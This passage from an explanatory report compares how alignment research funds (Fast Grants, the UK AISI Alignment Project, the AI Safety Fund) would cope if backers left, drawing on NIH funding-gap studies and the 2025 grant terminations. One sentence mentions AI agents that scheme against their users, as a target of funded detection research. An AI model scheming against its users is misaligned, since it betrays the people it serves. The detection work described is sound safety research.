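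Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI can also provide cloud computing. Few of the projects it described resemble the Superalignment team's experiments. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and Stanford researchers want to make the results of training more predictable. The project most similar to OpenAI's work is at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, where one component of a model proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Members of the Superalignment team had worked on a similar idea in their prover-verifier paper.

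OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the project. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would let UK AISI fund more of the proposals that had already passed review. But the seven advisory board members named in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* include Bengio, whose organisation won one of the awards, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board of directors. UK AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board chose the projects, so the two men may have had no part in the selection.

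### One team or a shared fund

The three programmes would fail in different ways if a backer left.

| | Fast Grants | FAR AI's programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $10 million | $12 million | £27 million |
| Source of the money | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Open Philanthropy | more than a dozen companies, charities and public bodies |
| Who chooses | OpenAI | FAR AI, from nominations | UK AISI, with expert reviewers |
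| Awards with a named recipient | four found | four listed | all 60 |
| Likely loss if OpenAI leaves | the whole programme after current grants end | none directly | about a fifth of the money |

The money already promised through the Fast Grants turned out to be fairly safe, so recipients could finish their projects. But anything that depended on the team was at risk, and recipients had nobody obvious to ask for a renewal. There was also no public list of the grants, so another funder that wanted to take over the best projects would first have had to find them.

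If OpenAI withdrew from the Alignment Project, the programme would lose at most 21% of its money. If UK AISI spent all £27 million on the first 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each, so losing OpenAI's share before it arrived would mean about 12 fewer projects. The other 48 could go ahead, and a new donor could still use the reviewers and the list of rejected applicants. UK AISI planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

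A fund with several donors still depends on the organization that manages it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum then took over, and the fund made 11 new grants worth more than $5 million in total. The work continued, but control passed from an independent manager to an association founded by the same four companies. The fund's grants pay for, among other things, ways to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

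If ministers closed UK AISI or changed its purpose, the Alignment Project would also need a new manager. Its contributors include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. These companies all depend on the AI industry doing well, so several might cut their contributions together in a downturn.

OpenAI argued that companies should do the alignment research that needs the most advanced models and large amounts of compute, and that outsiders should pursue theory and unusual ideas. The shared fund's grants of up to £1 million suit that division, but the fund was never meant to cover the companies' part. If a company cuts its own alignment research, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in 2024, the outsiders it pays don't have the models or compute to take over that work.

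## Interrupted grants in biomedical science

Nobody can say what ARC, Levine or the Superalignment team would have done if their backers had stayed, because there is no comparable group of alignment researchers who kept their funding. In biomedical science, economists can compare staff who had a gap in funding with staff who didn't, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards many similar grants and pays some of them late.

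### Late money and the people it paid

The standard NIH grant to the head of a laboratory, called an R01, lasts four or five years, after which the head must apply to renew it. Even when the renewal succeeds, the new money can arrive weeks or months after the old money runs out, for example because Congress passed the budget late or reviewers rejected the first application.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines how these delays affected the people the grants employed. It covers only grants that the NIH renewed, and counts a laboratory as interrupted if the gap in funding was longer than 30 days. About a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 had such a gap, and half of those gaps lasted less than about three months.

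Tham and colleagues used payroll records from 33 universities to identify everyone paid from a laboratory head's grants in the year before the R01 expired. They used confidential tax and unemployment insurance records to find each person's employers and earnings from 2005 to 2018, and checked who appeared in the 2020 census and who was still publishing biomedical papers. Their main sample was 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01. Another 13,500 people worked in 1,200 laboratories with more than one.

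The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It measured how much an outcome changed in interrupted laboratories after the grant expired, then subtracted the change in laboratories whose grants expired in the same year but were renewed on time. The subtraction accounts for people who would have left anyway. In the continuously funded single-grant laboratories, 4.2% of staff had no US employment a year before expiry and 12.3% had none five years after it, a rise of 8.1 percentage points. The rise was about 3 points larger in interrupted laboratories. If their staff had also started at 4.2%, about 15.3% would have had no US employment after five years.

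Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 40%, but they are comparing the 3 points with the 8.1-point rise that would have happened anyway. Compared with the 12.3%, the increase is about a quarter.

### Were the two groups alike?

The method works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the interruption. That can't be observed, but Tham and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging in the five years before expiry. The groups also had similar staff numbers, mixes of posts and NIH funding. The interrupted laboratories published more, about 12 papers a year against 9, so late funding wasn't a sign of a weak laboratory. Adjusting for how many times the laboratory's head had to resubmit the application, a rough measure of what reviewers thought of it, changed the estimate only from 3.0 to 3.2 points.

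The most persuasive check comes from laboratories with several R01s, which did not lose staff in the same way when a grant was interrupted. If a hidden problem, such as a disorganised head, had caused the losses elsewhere, these laboratories should have lost staff too. They were about twice as large and better funded, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result fits what laboratory heads said in interviews. A head with a second grant can move salaries onto it until the first one resumes.

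### Who left

| Staff | Number in the study | Extra rise in the share without US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, one R01 | 900 | 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Doctoral students and postdocs, one R01 | 1,300 | 6.1 points |
| Technicians, other staff and undergraduates, one R01 | 2,000 | 2.6 points, weak evidence |
| Everyone, one R01 | 4,200 | 3.0 points |
| Everyone, several R01s | 13,500 | −0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero |

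Universities generally kept paying faculty, while trainees were on temporary contracts that depended on the grant. About half of the additional people without US employment were also missing from the 2020 census and had probably moved abroad. Among trainees, the share was about 70%. Most of them don't seem to have continued their research in another country, since people with no publications in a given year made up 87% of the overall increase.

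Staff of interrupted laboratories who kept working in the US earned about 20% less than their continuously funded peers. They were more likely to move to another university job, but no more likely to move to industry. Staff of interrupted laboratories were 5 percentage points less likely to be working at a university immediately after the gap, but this difference closed after two years as the comparison group left too. Some of the damage was therefore only that people left universities earlier than they otherwise would have.

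The estimate is based on a small number of people. About 20% of the sample, or 840 people, worked in interrupted laboratories, and 3% of that group is about 25 people. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the evidence that interruptions push people out is much better than the evidence on how many leave.

Longer gaps did no more harm than shorter ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share without US employment by 4.5 percentage points. Longer gaps raised it by 1.1, which could be chance, but the figures are too imprecise to show that short gaps are worse. Tham and colleagues concluded that universities can't bridge even a short gap. Short gaps probably also do harm because nobody knows in advance how long they will last. One lab head said a technician had already started a new job by the time the money arrived. Another worked under a union contract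 that required six months' warning to staff if their funding wasn't secure.

### What the records left out

US tax records don't cover jobs abroad, so someone with a good research job in Germany counts as having no US employment. The records also don't show whether someone without a job is looking for work, has retired or is raising children.

Tham and colleagues left out laboratories whose grants the NIH never renewed, although only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Those laboratories presumably lost more staff. People in continuously funded laboratories may also have left because they feared a gap that never came, which would make the measured effect too small. The study counts people and their papers, so it can't show whether laboratories finished the experiments that departed staff had begun.

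### Stem cell research after 2001

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracks a research direction rather than the people working on it. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, but had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from federally funded work.

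Furman and colleagues took 16 core stem cell papers published before the policy and counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year up to 2007. They did the same for core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had made that breakthrough in the same year as the one in stem cells, and no policy restricted it. If other countries were catching up across biology, American work would lose ground in RNA interference too, so Furman and colleagues attributed any additional American decline in stem cell work to the policy and the uncertainty around it.

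American follow-on work was 35–40% below the expected level overall, nearly 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The decline began in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to explain all of it. The NIH had already stopped considering stem cell proposals after the 2000 election, and Furman and colleagues think the resulting uncertainty discouraged researchers.

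Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. The number of papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but was unaffected afterwards. Foreign partners could supply cell lines and government money that the Americans couldn't get.

Wealthy universities could also pay for the work themselves. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants in December 2005, so state money can't explain why the recovery began. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his effort in the field. Work on new lines required raising private money and equipping a separate laboratory with its own staff.

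The 59% is a relative figure, so it could reflect an American decline or faster growth abroad. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were spending more on stem cells in these years, and the comparison with RNA interference can't account for foreign growth specific to stem cell research.

When Furman and colleagues instead compared embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because a laboratory could easily switch between the two kinds of research. But switching away from embryonic cells would have widened the gap, so the smaller gap suggests either that the policy also hurt adult and animal stem cell research or that America's share of all stem cell research was shrinking for other reasons.

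### The 2025 terminations

In early 2025 the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to public records analysed in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The agency also froze 1,534 grants between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes, reports that the NIH had rarely terminated grants before, and then mostly in cases of misconduct.

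Early-career researchers and women lost a disproportionate number of grants. According to R&D World's *Women, early-career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts*, graduate students, postdocs and assistant professors are especially vulnerable because they usually concentrate on one grant. That fits the difference Tham and colleagues found between laboratories with one R01 and those with several. Oliveira and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data what happened to people afterwards, and Oliveira told Fierce Biotech's *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest* that he was only now starting to study the long-term effects.

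Surveys give an early and probably exaggerated picture. In *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, a pilot survey, 46.7% of respondents said one of their main concerns was no longer wanting a research career, and 60% were considering research outside the US. All the published percentages would fit a sample of just 30 people, and researchers hurt by the cuts were probably more willing to answer. Worries also don't predict departures well, because far more people consider leaving a disrupted field than leave it.

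The NIH terminated many of these grants because of their subject, much as Good Ventures left some areas in 2024. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* reports a survey answered by 941 of 1,918 investigators with terminated grants. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who led the survey, worried that the field would lose researchers who couldn't or wouldn't "pivot" to new topics, along with the students they would have trained.

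Some funding was restored, but often too late for labs to keep their staff. Joan Brugge, who studies the origins of breast cancer at Harvard, had a seven-year, $7 million grant that the government froze in April 2025. By the time it restored the grant in September, she had lost seven of her 18 staff, according to WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026). Private donors paid for two posts for at least a year, but applicants were wary. During the freeze, the government barred Harvard researchers from applying for new multi-year grants, so she missed the renewal deadline, and her funding was due to end in August 2026.

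Shahin Lockman's HIV research partnership in Botswana ended the contracts of 240 of its 300 full-time staff after the US government terminated eight grants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025). The partnership rehired some of them on short contracts and laid off dozens permanently.

### Sean Eddy's laboratory and its software

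Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, employed more than a dozen people when the NIH terminated his funding in 2025. He has since let almost all of them go and helped them find jobs elsewhere. Eddy, then 60, told Texas Public Radio that the loss had set his laboratory back a decade and that he probably could not recover from it at his stage of career (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*).

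Eddy's group's software includes HMMER and Infernal, which find distant relatives of a known protein, DNA or RNA sequence. Scientists around the world still use these tools, and Eddy keeps coming across them in papers he picks up more or less at random. Those papers are evidence that the software still works, but not that anyone is improving it, so counting them would not reveal what happened to the laboratory. The same caution applies to an alignment method that outsiders keep using after its inventors disperse.

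The grant may have been small compared with the loss. NIH RePORTER lists $522,781 in fiscal year 2024 for *HMMER and Infernal*, a project due to end in June 2026. If this was the terminated grant, and Eddy had no others, about a year of funding remained. A new donor could replace that money far more easily than it could replace the team.

### What carries over to alignment research

Permanent posts protected NIH researchers, but few people who live on alignment grants have one. Levine, as a professor, was in roughly the same position as the NIH faculty. Independent researchers are more exposed than postdocs because they have no university that might find them some teaching or a few months' bridging money. More than 3 extra people in 100 would therefore probably leave when a funder of such researchers fails.

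Every funding gap that Tham and colleagues studied ended, usually within months, whereas the Future Fund never reopened. The closest comparison is with Future Fund grantees who got replacement money. Open Philanthropy's pause lasted about seven weeks, well within the range of gap lengths at which NIH laboratories lost staff. Some grantees had probably accepted other work before they got an answer, and they wouldn't appear in any list of people the rescue missed.

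Alignment researchers have much better outside offers than most biologists. Several former Superalignment staff probably moved to higher-paying jobs, the opposite of the 20% pay loss in the NIH data. Employment and earnings are therefore poor measures of harm here, since a researcher who leaves alignment to make a chatbot faster is as lost to the field as a postdoc who stops publishing.

Any count of departures also has to exclude ordinary turnover, as it does for NIH laboratories. In the laboratories Tham and colleagues studied, about 90% of staff worked at US universities in the year their grant expired and about 60% did five years later, a drop of about six percentage points a year. Turnover at that rate couldn't explain Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, though people may change jobs faster at AI companies than at universities.

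Much alignment research depends less on equipment than stem cell research did. But projects that need a company's unreleased models face a higher barrier than Gage did. A rich donor could build a second stem cell laboratory but could not replace access to those models, so outside researchers have to work with the company, much as American biologists worked with foreign colleagues.

The stem cell recovery also depended on donors and foreign governments that were increasing their funding at the time. American biologists had fewer alternatives after 2025 because the NIH was slow to make new awards. Jeremy Berg, a former senior NIH official, counted about 2,300 new grants at one point in 2026, roughly half as many as a year earlier. A government spokesman blamed the delays on the shutdown and congressional Democrats and said timelines had returned to normal.

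Future Fund grantees had to look for money during Open Philanthropy's pause. By 2026, AI safety funders expected to spend more than three times as much as they had in 2025. A research direction that a few people had kept working on until then could recover, as stem cell research did, but the money came too late for students who had left in early 2023.
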